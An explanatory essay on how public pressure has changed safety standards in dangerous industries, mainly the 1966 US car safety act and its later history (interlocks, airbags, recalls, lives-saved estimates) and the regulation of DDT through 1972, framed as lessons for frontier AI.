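# When Public Pressure Has Changed Safety Standards in Dangerous Industries, and What That Implies for Frontier AI

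## What does it mean for public pressure to change a safety standard?

Governments set safety standards for cars, pesticides, reactors, laboratories and many other sources of danger. A safety standard specifies how a product, process or experiment must perform, or how people must carry it out. Public pressure is action that people outside government and industry take to influence officials or firms, through publicity, protest, petitions, votes, strikes, boycotts and lawsuits. Campaigners have used it to seek stricter standards in many dangerous industries, and some now use it on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them.

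The size of a campaign is a poor guide to what it wins. On 12 June 1982 demonstrators marched through New York to call for an end to the nuclear arms race. The Michigan Daily's *Disarmament Rally* (1982) gave crowd estimates from 500,000 to a million, and according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* it was the largest political rally in American history to that date. No binding freeze followed. Yet in 1965 a little-known lawyer, Ralph Nader, published a book about dangerous cars, and together with a Senate hearing it helped to produce, within a year, a federal law ordering safety standards for new cars. The contrast needs explaining, even though a car standard binds manufacturers who sell in one country and a freeze needed the consent of a rival superpower.

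### From attention to practice

A campaign that ends in safer products usually passes through six stages, and a campaign can fail at any of them. People notice a danger (attention), and officials take it up for decision (the agenda). A legislature passes a statute, an agency turns the statute into a specific standard, inspectors and courts enforce the standard, and firms or laboratories change what they do (practice). *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) divides the middle stages into agenda setting, the content of a bill, its passage and its implementation, and reports that protest has most effect on agenda setting.

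Occupy Wall Street failed near the start. Its members camped in lower Manhattan in September 2011 and drew wide news coverage. Some drafted manifestos with workable ideas, but *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, recounts that others rejected the idea of making feasible demands, and officials had no proposal to take up. The Townsend Plan, a movement for old-age pensions, got further. It quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, but it could not present coherent testimony to Congress, and opponents used its call for pensions of $200 a month against the more modest bill it sponsored. The movement did eventually have influence. Amenta and colleagues note that legislators it endorsed raised spending on old-age programmes.

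Passing a statute leaves much undecided. In the 1966 car safety act, the U.S. Congress told a cabinet secretary to "establish by order appropriate Federal motor vehicle safety standards" and required each standard to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". Officials still had to work out what a brake or a seat belt must do. They could have written weak standards, or written them only after the public had stopped paying attention.

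The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulation normally decays in this way. Melnick summarises the argument in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998): a brief period of agitation produces a law and a commission, the public turns to other matters, and the commission, left alone with the firms it regulates, starts to avoid conflict with them and eventually gives in. Reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this theory and wrote environmental statutes to prevent such decay, with detailed rules, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue. Melnick judges that they largely succeeded. The wording of a statute can therefore reduce the risk that regulation decays after it passes.

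### Binding rules and weaker outcomes

A binding rule is a requirement that a government or court can enforce with penalties. Campaigns often end in something weaker, which newspapers and campaigners may still report as a victory.

Voluntary commitments are the most common substitute for an enforceable standard. In the mid-1970s biologists agreed to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. No one could have punished a laboratory for ignoring the pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976, but these governed only researchers with NIH money. In February 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance covering all such research in the city. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presents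 this history as evidence that self-policing by scientists falls short. The history also shows that voluntary commitments can lead to stronger rules, since the scientists' own recommendations became the basis of the NIH guidelines.

Symbolic votes are weaker still. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the nuclear freeze, though town meetings have no authority over missiles. Such votes can show politicians what voters think. Legislatures can also pass symbolic measures, which Amenta and colleagues describe as one-time benefits designed mainly to reassure voters or other bystanders.

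Concessions by companies are harder to classify, because they can change practice without any law. European supermarkets removed genetically modified food from their shelves in the late 1990s after campaigns aimed directly at them, and the effect on shoppers was immediate. But a firm that gives in to a boycott can reverse its decision once the boycott ends, and its competitors do not have to follow.

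The effect of public pressure is the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened without it. Whether campaigners got what they asked for is an incomplete measure, because a movement can miss all of its far-reaching goals and still win a good deal for the people it represents, or achieve all of its small goals to little effect. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* points out that some results even run against the campaigners' wishes.

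### Three tests of influence

A campaign does not necessarily cause the rule that follows it. History.com's *This Day In History* traces the 1966 car safety act "directly" to Nader's efforts. But according to an abstract in the NCJRS database, a US Justice Department research library, road death rates rose in the early 1960s, and pioneers of crash-injury research gave the new political activism its technical foundation. The rising deaths might eventually have brought a law even without a campaign. Amenta and colleagues cite a clearer example from the history of affirmative action, in which looking only at who benefited would credit the wrong campaigns. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from Labor Department regulations that their organisations had made little effort to obtain, while white ethnic groups campaigned for the same benefits and failed.

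Three tests help to separate influence from coincidence: timing, evidence of officials' reasons, and comparison with places or periods that lacked the pressure.

The timing test is whether officials changed course after the pressure began. Utilities had already cancelled many planned nuclear plants, and safety regulation was already tightening, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. This rules out the popular story that the accident ended U.S. reactor construction. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress describes the 1966 car act as much more stringent than the bill that the administration first sent to Congress. An administration bill existed in any case, so timing also narrows the question to why Congress made it stricter.

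Evidence of officials' reasons comes from drafts, testimony, memoirs and records of votes. For Amenta and colleagues, a convincing claim of influence has to show that campaigners changed leaders' plans, the content of proposals, the votes of key legislators, or the speed or manner of implementation. A public speech made after a decision is poor evidence of officials' reasons, and a private memorandum written beforehand is better. When President Lyndon Johnson signed the car act, he promised to "cut down this senseless loss of lives". He may well have been sincere, but few politicians would announce at a signing ceremony that a campaign had pressured them into acting.

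Comparison is the hardest of the three tests, because places with strong campaigns usually differ from other places in other ways too. Cambridge required a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal guidelines, so local pressure there probably added something. But Cambridge also had Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a combative mayor. Surprisingly, one study of women's suffrage in Amenta and colleagues' review found that the movement had no effect in the states where it mobilised, apparently because the conditions that helped it recruit did not help it persuade legislators.

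*The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) reviewed two decades of journal articles and found that most often neither opinion nor advocacy influenced policy, so it makes sense to apply these tests with some initial scepticism.

### Why firms usually organise better

That scepticism stems partly from who pays for a safety rule and who gains from it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson made this argument in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which DeLong reviewed for lawyers in *Models of Regulation* (1982). Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many, and associated each combination with a different kind of politics.

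| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Most safety rules belong in the top right-hand cell. Suppose a new part adds $20 to the cost of each of five million cars. A handful of manufacturers together face a $100 million bill, so each has good reason to hire lobbyists. Each driver gains a slightly smaller chance of injury, which gives them little reason to write to a senator. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why the drivers' numbers do not make up for this. Each driver can enjoy the safer car whether or not they join the campaign, so most leave the work to others. Coglianese, writing on the economic theory of regulation, adds that voters have little incentive even to learn about the policies on offer, which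 makes it hard for them to punish a politician who votes against their interests.

The gap shows in who has representatives in Washington. Of nearly 14,000 organised interests in a 2006 directory, about 52% were corporations, trade associations or professional associations, and 4% were public interest groups. The gap also shows in how hard industry fought the stricter federal food and drug bill introduced in 1933. Burton's *What the Food Manufacturer Thinks of S. 1944* reported that the manufacturer was "doing his utmost to defeat it". The people whom unsafe food would have harmed could not have organised a reply, because they did not know they would be harmed.

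If this account were complete, there would be very few safety rules, but there are a great many. Wilson attributes them to entrepreneurs, his term for people who act on behalf of a public that will not organise itself. According to Melnick, Nader did this by labelling votes in Congress as for or against consumers. The press spread the labels, and candidates challenging sitting members used them. After Nader had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing so again was often sufficient.

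DeLong relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about how Wilson's scheme handles the common case in which nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics produces that distribution, and sorts issues by which side has organised. Industry is also not always united. Melnick cites American makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, who endorsed the treaty restricting them once they saw a profit in it. He adds that such firms were slow to join these efforts and are usually junior partners in them. Wilson's point still describes the usual starting position, which a campaign has to overcome.

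### Focusing events, salience and venue

A disaster can do some of the entrepreneur's work by drawing public and official attention to a risk. Political scientists call such a sudden, visible harm a focusing event. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, adds that these events are rare and that the public and officials learn of them at the same moment, so no one can quietly manage the news. They open what he calls a policy window, a short period in which advocates can attach a ready-made solution to the problem. Opponents gain from delay because the debate will shift from alarm to the cost of acting. Birkland stresses that an event does not guarantee a change in policy, though it may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend.

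The scale of a harm does not determine whether policy changes. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events in several industries and the policies that followed. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 preceded a law that phased in double hulls for tankers. Covid-19 killed millions, but by 2023 the theory that it escaped from a laboratory had led to no significant change in policy. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, yet European opposition to modified crops rose sharply after it. The list records only the order of events, so each entry would still have to pass the three tests.

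Majority support does not guarantee a change in standards either. Salience, the weight voters give an issue relative to others, also matters. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans have told pollsters that they want stronger background checks on buyers at gun shows, yet Congress has repeatedly voted the proposal down. Such polls don't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue, and the National Rifle Association can mobilise members who would.

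Public attention can rise and fall quickly. Bollier records in *Citizen Action and Other Big Ideas* that in 1966 the president of Campbell Soup called Nader's campaign a fad "of the same order of the hula hoop" and expected the public to move on within six months. That was a reasonable prediction about public attention in general, but Congress passed the car safety act the same year.

Campaigners who cannot make an issue more salient can sometimes take it to a different venue, meaning the legislature, agency, court, state, city or ballot where they seek a rule. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called policy monopolies, stable arrangements that control both how an issue is defined and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Changing venues is one way to break such a monopoly. Recombinant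 DNA looked like a technical matter while biologists discussed it with their funder, but became a question of neighbourhood safety once a city council took it up. National law can limit this strategy by displacing state or local rules, which lawyers call preemption.

The episodes below ended at very different points on the chain from attention to practice. The outcomes for nuclear power and genetically modified crops are those AI Impacts lists.

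| Episode | What campaigners asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Car safety, 1965–66 | Federal safety standards for new cars | A statute ordering binding standards |
| Pesticides, from 1962 | Limits on DDT and other long-lasting pesticides | Binding federal restrictions, including an end to most uses of DDT |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Public control over risky experiments | NIH guidelines and binding local rules in Cambridge, but no federal statute |
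| Nuclear freeze, early 1980s | A halt to the US and Soviet arms race | Symbolic votes and a vast petition, but no binding freeze |
| Nuclear power in Italy, after 1986 | An end to nuclear power | A referendum that led to the closure of every plant |
| Modified crops in Europe, late 1990s | Removal from shops and fields | Supermarket withdrawals, national bans and a de facto EU moratorium |
| US gun-show background checks | Stronger checks on buyers | Repeated defeat in Congress |

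## How did car safety become federal law, and did the law hold?

For two decades after the Second World War, American officials treated road deaths mainly as a problem of careless driving. President Harry Truman opened a national safety conference in 1946 by attacking reckless drivers and states that would sell anyone a licence for a quarter. The conference produced an Action Program that covered accident records, licensing, traffic law, school lessons, road design and publicity, according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*. The program's promoters did not add a section on vehicle engineering until 1960.

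Car makers had reason to encourage this view, since better driving cost them nothing. In 1961 the president of General Motors (GM), John Gordon, called the idea of a nearly crashproof car the "wholly unrealistic" thesis of "amateur engineers". Car makers also paid for part of the safety movement. Four car executives founded the Automotive Safety Foundation in 1937. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024) recounts Nader's claim that car and insurance companies paid the two men who ran the President's Committee for Traffic Safety from a government office. The National Safety Council, which Nader also criticised, answered that car and related industries supplied only about 14% of what it spent on traffic programmes in 1965.

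The industry also believed that buyers would not pay for safety. Ford advertised safety features in 1956 and finished second to Chevrolet, and "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars" became the industry's stock reply to critics. Nader pointed out that Ford's figures showed strong demand for the safety options. A decade after the campaign, the Ford executive Lee Iacocca was still saying that "styling sells cars and safety does not", as quoted in Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*.

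### A second collision

Injury researchers had meanwhile reached a different view. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, studied how people survived long falls and found that survival depended heavily on what the body struck and how the force was spread. Later researchers applied this to cars by distinguishing the first collision, when the car hits a tree or another car, from the second, when the occupant hits the inside of the car a moment later. According to Time's essay, three-fifths of passenger deaths came from striking the instrument panel, roof or windshield, or from being thrown out of the car.

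Focusing on the second collision, when occupants hit the inside of the car, gave campaigners a remedy that did not depend on reforming drivers. A padded dashboard or a steering column that collapses on impact protects a bad driver as well as a good one. In a 1964 book, William Haddon, a public health physician in New York State, and his colleagues argued that accidents were a health problem that could be tackled with the same methods as disease. This approach also shifted responsibility from the drivers of some 90 million vehicles to a handful of manufacturers.

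Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat, gave these researchers their first public forum in Congress through a House subcommittee on traffic safety formed in 1956. He proposed a modest bill requiring the government to buy only cars that met safety standards. The House passed it in 1959 and 1962, but it died in the Senate, and Nader blamed the industry. It became law in August 1964 only after Roberts agreed to support a senator's bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. Roberts lost his seat that November, when Barry Goldwater's popularity in Alabama unseated five Democrats.

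The General Services Administration, which bought the government's cars, then drew up 17 requirements. It let company engineers comment on the final draft until the draft went to the printers. Nader complained that the requirements mostly endorsed equipment already on sale. Time agreed that manufacturers had got them softened, but reported that the government still insisted on better steering columns, padding and door latches.

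### From an obscure book to a unanimous vote

Road deaths rose from about 38,000 in 1961 to more than 49,000 in 1965. More driving explained some of the increase, but the death rate per mile, which had fallen for decades, was rising too. That made it harder to defend the existing safety programmes. Congress responded in August 1965 by passing the Baldwin Amendment, asking every state to adopt a highway safety programme. The House had wanted to withhold road money from states that refused, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the penalty.

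Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut had opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety that March. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an assistant secretary of labor, had already hired Nader in 1964 as a part-time consultant at $50 a day, but Nader's report for the department went unnoticed. Nader then advised Ribicoff's subcommittee without pay, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022).

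Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared on 30 November 1965. The first chapter accused GM of selling a car, the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear end could break away and cause it to roll over. The rest attacked the industry's designs and the safety organisations it financed. The book sold modestly at first. (In 1972 federal investigators concluded that the 1960–63 Corvair handled at least as well as some comparable cars, so the most famous charge in the book was also one of the more doubtful ones.)

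President Johnson promised highway safety legislation in his State of the Union address in January 1966, and on 1 February the Washington Post endorsed federal minimum standards for car design. Johnson sent Congress his bill on 2 March. It allowed but did not require the Secretary of Commerce to set standards, and no new features could have become compulsory before the 1970 models. Ribicoff objected that 50 million unregulated cars would be built before then. Time's *Toward Safer Cars* reported similar complaints from other senators, including the Republican Norris Cotton, who compared federal spending on traffic safety unfavourably with spending on the safety of ducks.

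Within days of Johnson's message, newspapers and magazines reported that GM had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. The detectives had asked his acquaintances about his personal life and whether he was anti-Semitic, and the articles alleged that women had been sent to entrap him. On 9 March GM admitted to a "routine investigation" but denied any harassment. Ribicoff, who saw a possible attempt to intimidate a witness, summoned GM's president, James Roche. On 22 March, before a national television audience, Roche said he had not known of the investigation and apologised to Nader. Ribicoff told Nader that the detectives had spent $6,700 and found nothing against him. Nader's book became a bestseller.

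A week later the Senate passed a separate tyre safety bill by 79 votes to 0, according to Voteview, an archive of congressional roll calls. The car makers retreated in stages. They first opposed any bill, then offered to accept one that gave the Secretary only discretionary power and left standards to the industry and the states, working through a body called the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission. By the House hearings they were asking for mandatory standards, though still with a large role for the commission. The Justice Department warned that the industry's plan would largely let the industry decide when to introduce new safety devices.

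The Senate passed a strengthened bill 76 to 0 on 24 June 1966, and the House passed an even stronger one 371 to 0 on 17 August. Negotiators mostly kept the tougher House language. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September, just over six months after proposing the weaker version.

### What the Act required, and what it left out

The Act ordered the Secretary of Commerce to issue initial standards by 31 January 1967 and revised ones a year later, and these deadlines made the standards hard to postpone. It made them binding by banning the sale of new vehicles that did not meet them and letting inspectors enter factories. It also required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects.

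The industry did win some protection. The Secretary had to consult the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, and manufacturers and dealers got a minority of seats on an advisory council. Fines could not exceed $1,000 per violation or $400,000 for a related series, so a company would reach the limit after 400 unlawful cars. Industry lobbyists kept out criminal penalties, so no executive risked prison for knowingly selling a car that broke a standard. Even so, the trade paper Automotive News said the law "strips auto industry of freedom".

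### Was this mass pressure?

Americans were worried about road deaths before Nader became famous. Sports Illustrated's *The Safety Enigma* (1962) claimed that they had never before talked or done so much about traffic accidents. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that discontent with cars had been growing since the 1950s and that manufacturers were childish to blame it on a few critics. But the public had not organised around this concern. Nobody marched or went on strike for the 1966 Act, and its main advocates were a lawyer, some researchers, several journalists and a group of senators who could hold hearings.

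In 1966 the pressure was mostly publicity, and the most damaging part came from GM itself. A large consumer movement came later. Historian Lizabeth Cohen, cited in Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’* (2021), traces much of the consumer activism of the following years to Nader's fight with GM.

Johnson had promised a law before the detectives became news, so the scandal can help explain why the law was strict but not why it was proposed. Helen Kahn, who covered Washington for Automotive News, wrote that Nader had largely created the public awareness behind the administration's bill. She also reported that the House toughened its version to avoid appearing to have "sold out" to the industry. Her account is good evidence of officials' reasons because she was writing at the time, for readers who disliked the result. According to the Levin Center, the former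 GM executive Robert Lutz, who did not admire Nader, conceded fifty years later that the book "had a seminal effect".

A comparison within the same Congress also suggests that publicity mattered. In 1965, House and Senate negotiators dropped a penalty for states without safety programmes. In 1966, after the scandal, the same members passed a companion law, the Highway Safety Act, with such a penalty. But other things had changed besides publicity. Deaths had kept rising, the president had taken up the subject, and the House committee complained that voluntary standards had produced "no real progress".

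Without Nader and the GM affair, Congress would probably still have passed a car safety law in the late 1960s. Johnson wanted one, and he had the largest Democratic majority in the House since 1936. The law would probably have looked more like his first bill, with discretionary standards and a later start. Publicity therefore seems to have affected how strict the law was and how soon it applied more than whether it passed.

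### Drivers and judges push back

The first standards took effect on 1 January 1968, under an agency, led by Haddon, that later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They covered collapsible steering columns, padded dashboards, dual brakes, stronger door latches and shoulder belts. Congress had told officials to base these first rules on existing standards, so many of them required equipment that was already common or available.

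Most people did not wear their seat belts, so the agency next ordered manufacturers to install passive restraints, devices such as airbags or automatic belts that protect occupants who do nothing. Nader had told the Senate in 1966 that such measures were more reliable than those requiring people's repeated cooperation. The industry sued before the rule took effect, as the Act allowed. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled for Chrysler and struck down most of the rule, because the Act required objective standards and the rule's crash test was not objective enough.

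Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, their 2017 history of NHTSA, that the decision left only one alternative in place, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. The agency had opposed this device, but Iacocca had championed it at Ford, and it had entered the proposed rule after President Nixon met Ford officials. Interlocks appeared in 1974 models, and drivers complained to Congress in large numbers.

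Congress banned the interlock that year, along with any belt warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over some future safety rules, a kind of power the Supreme Court later held unconstitutional. Supporters of the interlock had estimated it might save 10,000 lives a year.

This was the clearest case of mass pressure in the Act's history, and it removed a safety standard, even though the Act itself had passed unanimously. Wilson's scheme helps explain why. A stronger door latch imposed its cost on a few manufacturers, who passed it on in a price increase that buyers hardly noticed. The interlock was a small but very noticeable daily inconvenience to millions of drivers, who did not need an organisation to point it out.

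Airbags took much longer. According to NCJRS's abstract of a book on the dispute, GM joined the rest of the industry between 1974 and 1977 to defeat the passive restraint rule. The Carter administration issued a new version in 1977. The Reagan administration, which had promised relief to a struggling car industry, rescinded it in 1981 before it took effect.

The insurer State Farm challenged the rescission, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour. The Court held that an agency must justify withdrawing a standard under the same test as adopting one, and that NHTSA had never properly considered simply requiring airbags. State Farm had a financial interest in preventing injuries, so its suit was not a citizens' campaign. But it could sue only because Congress had made the standards law. If carmakers had only promised to fit airbags, they could have dropped the promise in 1981 without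 having to justify it in court.

Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued the next rule in 1984. It required manufacturers to phase in passive restraints unless states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Car makers, hoping to avoid airbags, began to lobby for belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met Dole's conditions, so the federal rule survived. In 1991, 22 years after officials first proposed passive restraints, Congress required front airbags in all new cars and light trucks by the late 1990s.

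### From standards to recalls

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst argued that the airbag dispute was part of a wider retreat, in which NHTSA largely gave up setting demanding standards and turned to recalling defective cars. Between 1968 and 1978, the agency lost six of the ten cases in which companies challenged its rules. Judges asked for real-world proof that a new technology was practicable, but manufacturers had little reason to put it in cars until a rule required it.

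Courts treated recalls far more favorably. The agency could prove a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in a part that mattered for safety, without showing that anyone had been hurt. The 1974 law that banned interlocks also made manufacturers repair recalled cars free of charge. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80.

The change mattered because defects cause few crashes. A federal survey published in 2008 attributed 2.4% of crashes to the condition of the vehicle, including worn tyres and poor maintenance. Recalls usually cannot save people in the other 97%, where a driver makes a mistake or the road is bad, but standards for steering columns or seat belts can.

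Bernstein's theory that agencies decay by giving in to the firms they regulate only partly fits this history. NHTSA began by issuing ambitious rules and lost in court, and Mashaw and Harfst blame the legal system more than the industry for what followed. But the industry knew how to use that system. One executive reportedly said that companies fought even minor proposals so that the agency would "never get to the big ones".

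Coglianese disputed that NHTSA had retreated from rulemaking in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He argued that the agency had continued to issue many rules and that recalls did not increase after its defeats in court. He accepted that output fell, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–76 to 19 in 1977–86. Mashaw and Harfst replied that a count of documents is a poor measure of their effect. Using NHTSA's figures, they showed that about 98% of the cost that federal standards added to a 2001 car came from standards already in force for 1974 models or from later upgrades to two of them.

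Coglianese argues more convincingly that the agency kept making rules, but the cost figures suggest Mashaw and Harfst are right that it stopped forcing new technology on manufacturers. When NHTSA became more active again after 2000, it mostly required equipment that companies were already installing, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

### Did the standards save lives?

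In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the federal safety standards had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman estimated how death rates before 1966 had varied with factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers, and used those relationships to project death rates without regulation. Actual death rates after 1966 were about as high as he projected. Fewer car occupants died than projected, but more pedestrians did. Peltzman concluded that drivers who felt safer took more risks, and that this offset virtually all of the benefit.

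The injury researcher Leon Robertson challenged the projection in 1977. He objected that Peltzman's data included vehicles the car standards did not cover, such as motorcycles, and that reasonable changes to the model altered the result. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that drivers offset some of the gain, but that the standards saved many lives on balance.

NHTSA's own estimate is much more favourable. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, calculated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. He started with the people who did die, then estimated how many more would have died without the equipment, using earlier studies of crash data that measured how much each device reduces the risk of death. Suppose that 381 belted drivers died in frontal crashes in cars with airbags and collapsible steering columns. Without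 the airbags, about 510 would have died; without belts as well, 879; and without the collapsible steering columns as well, 1,000. The three devices therefore saved 619 people. Kahane repeated this calculation for each type of crash and each year.

| Year | Estimated lives saved | Share of potential occupant deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 115 | 0.4% |
| 1972 | 2,226 | 5.2% |
| 1984 | 4,835 | 13.6% |
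| 1988 | 11,292 | 24.7% |
| 2012 | 27,621 | 55.9% |

These figures cast some doubt on Peltzman's test. Older cars stay on the road for years, so by Kahane's estimate the new equipment was preventing only about 5% of potential deaths by 1972, when Peltzman's data ended. A national projection could easily miss an effect of that size. But Kahane's method cannot rule out riskier driving either, because it takes the crashes as given. If a driver speeds because his airbag makes him feel safe, then crashes and survives, the method counts a life saved. The later evidence makes it hard to believe that riskier driving cancelled all of the equipment's benefit, but it's still plausible that it cancelled some.

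It is also unclear how much of the total resulted from the law. Kahane counted all the safety equipment he could evaluate, including devices that companies installed before any rule required them. Mashaw and Harfst object that an earlier NHTSA study, which used the same method, measured progress against hypothetical cars that kept 1960 technology for four decades. Before the standards took effect, companies had voluntarily introduced all 18 of the life-saving car technologies that the study linked to them, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars.

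This objection has force, but political pressure sometimes influenced early adoption. When a witness told Ribicoff in 1966 that standards for government cars were already improving other cars, Ribicoff asked whether companies would have cooperated if Congress had not called them to testify. The Center for Auto Safety, the group Nader founded, on the other hand, appears to overstate the law's effect. It estimated that the legal changes had saved 3.5 million lives by 2014, a figure that seems to include nearly the whole fall in the death rate, even the part due to better roads, better medicine and an older population of drivers.

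Seat belts saved about 329,000 lives, more than half of NHTSA's total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. Federal standards had put belts in every new car by the late 1960s, but belts saved about 800 lives a year until states began to fine people for not wearing them. The number then rose to about 6,000 a year. Car makers had lobbied for those state laws, hoping to avoid the airbag rule.

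## How did public alarm about pesticides become law?

Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her book on the damage pesticides do, in September 1962, but the federal government did not ban most uses of DDT, the most famous pesticide, until June 1972. By contrast, Congress passed a car safety law within ten months of Ralph Nader's book. Part of the reason for the difference is that pesticides already had a regulator, the Department of Agriculture, whose main clients were the farmers who used them. No federal agency set safety standards for private cars in 1965, so Congress could create one.

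### A law written for farmers

American forces used DDT in the Second World War to kill the insects that carry typhus and malaria. Farmers began using it after 1945 because it was cheap, killed many kinds of insects and kept working long after spraying. That persistence later became the main complaint against it. DDT dissolves in fat and builds up along the food chain.

Congress passed the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) in 1947. *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972* (Large, 1973) describes its main aim as giving farmers a product that worked, with enough safety instructions to make it usable. A manufacturer registered each pesticide by sending its label to the Department of Agriculture, where officials checked that the claims were true and the directions adequate. Ignoring the directions was not an offence under the Act. The Act also gave outsiders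 no clear way to object, because Congress had apparently assumed that only manufacturers would care enough to sue.

Even a refusal had little effect. The department still had to register a product that failed the requirements, "under protest", as the federal appeals judge Bazelon (1971) later explained in *Environmental Defense Fund, Incorporated et al., Petitioners, v. William D. Ruckelshaus*. The product stayed on the market while officials reported the violation to a federal prosecutor, who might not act. This was close to what Wilson called client politics, because farmers and chemical firms got the benefits while the risks fell on people and wildlife with no part in the process.

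### Silent Spring and a narrow amendment

In *Silent Spring*, Carson, a marine biologist who had worked for the US Fish and Wildlife Service, described birds and fish dying after spraying programmes. Although she did not ask for an end to all chemical insecticides, the industry treated the book as an attack on modern farming. Velsicol, which made two of the chemicals she criticised, warned her publisher of a possible lawsuit. Monsanto published a parody about a country overrun by insects, and the manufacturers' trade association paid for a publicity campaign. These attacks probably helped keep the book in the news.

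President Kennedy asked his science advisers to examine pesticides, and they reported in May 1963. Theirs was the first of four reports by government committees between 1963 and 1969 that recommended phasing out DDT, according to *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), a survey by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). None of these reports were binding. Senator Ribicoff, who would soon give Nader a platform, also held hearings on pesticides.

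Congress made only one change, a 1964 amendment that abolished protest registration. The department could now cancel a registration, and a manufacturer who objected had to prove that the product was safe. But officials still decided whether to start a cancellation. Large cites a later House committee report that found officials had often failed to act promptly or effectively, even when they had reason to think a product was hazardous or useless. Seven years after *Silent Spring*, farmers could still legally spray DDT on cotton and many food crops.

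### Taking DDT to court

In 1966 the lawyer Victor Yannacone and a group of scientists sued a mosquito control commission on Long Island, New York, to stop it spraying DDT. The following year they founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) to bring more such cases. Their next important case was in Wisconsin, where state law let citizens ask officials for a formal ruling on whether a substance polluted the water. The hearing ran in Madison, with breaks, from December 1968 to May 1969, and scientists on both sides had to defend their evidence under cross-examination.

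The Wisconsin examiner ruled in 1970 that DDT was a pollutant. By 1975 eight states, including Wisconsin, had outlawed it except in emergencies, and EPA counted another 18 that had limited its use.

In October 1969 EDF and other environmental groups petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture for two remedies against DDT, cancellation and suspension. Cancellation would start a long process of scientific review and public hearings, during which DDT would stay on sale. Suspension would stop sales at once, but the law allowed it only to prevent an "imminent hazard to the public".

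The Secretary issued cancellation notices for four uses, on shade trees, tobacco, aquatic areas, and houses and gardens. Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) dismissed all four as insignificant. The Secretary invited comments on the remaining uses and did not respond to the request for suspension. In February the Environmental Defense Fund (1970) wrote to ask scientists for comments, so that the department would not hear mainly from pesticide makers and sellers.

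The groups also went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and won two rulings. In May 1970 the court rejected the department's argument that only manufacturers could challenge its decisions, holding that people exposed to DDT had an interest the Act protected and that environmental groups could represent them. It also treated the Secretary's silence on suspension as a refusal, which judges could review. Otherwise, an agency could have avoided the courts indefinitely by not making a decision.

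In the second ruling, in January 1971, Bazelon held that the law required cancellation notices whenever there was a "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety. The department had itself said that DDT caused cancer in test animals at large doses, that it was toxic to some birds, bees and fish, and that its use should continue to fall. Those statements amounted to a substantial question, so officials had to start the public process, whatever result they expected. Bazelon based this reading partly on the 1964 amendment, which had done little about DDT at first but whose stated purpose was to take doubtful products off the market.

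### A new agency overrules its examiner

By the time of this ruling, the Agriculture Department no longer regulated pesticides. President Nixon had created EPA, which took over the work in December 1970 under William Ruckelshaus, a lawyer from the Justice Department. Farmers were not the new agency's main clients, but it did not immediately side with the campaigners. It issued the notices under court order and twice refused to suspend DDT. In 1972 the court in effect gave it until 15 April to conduct meaningful proceedings.

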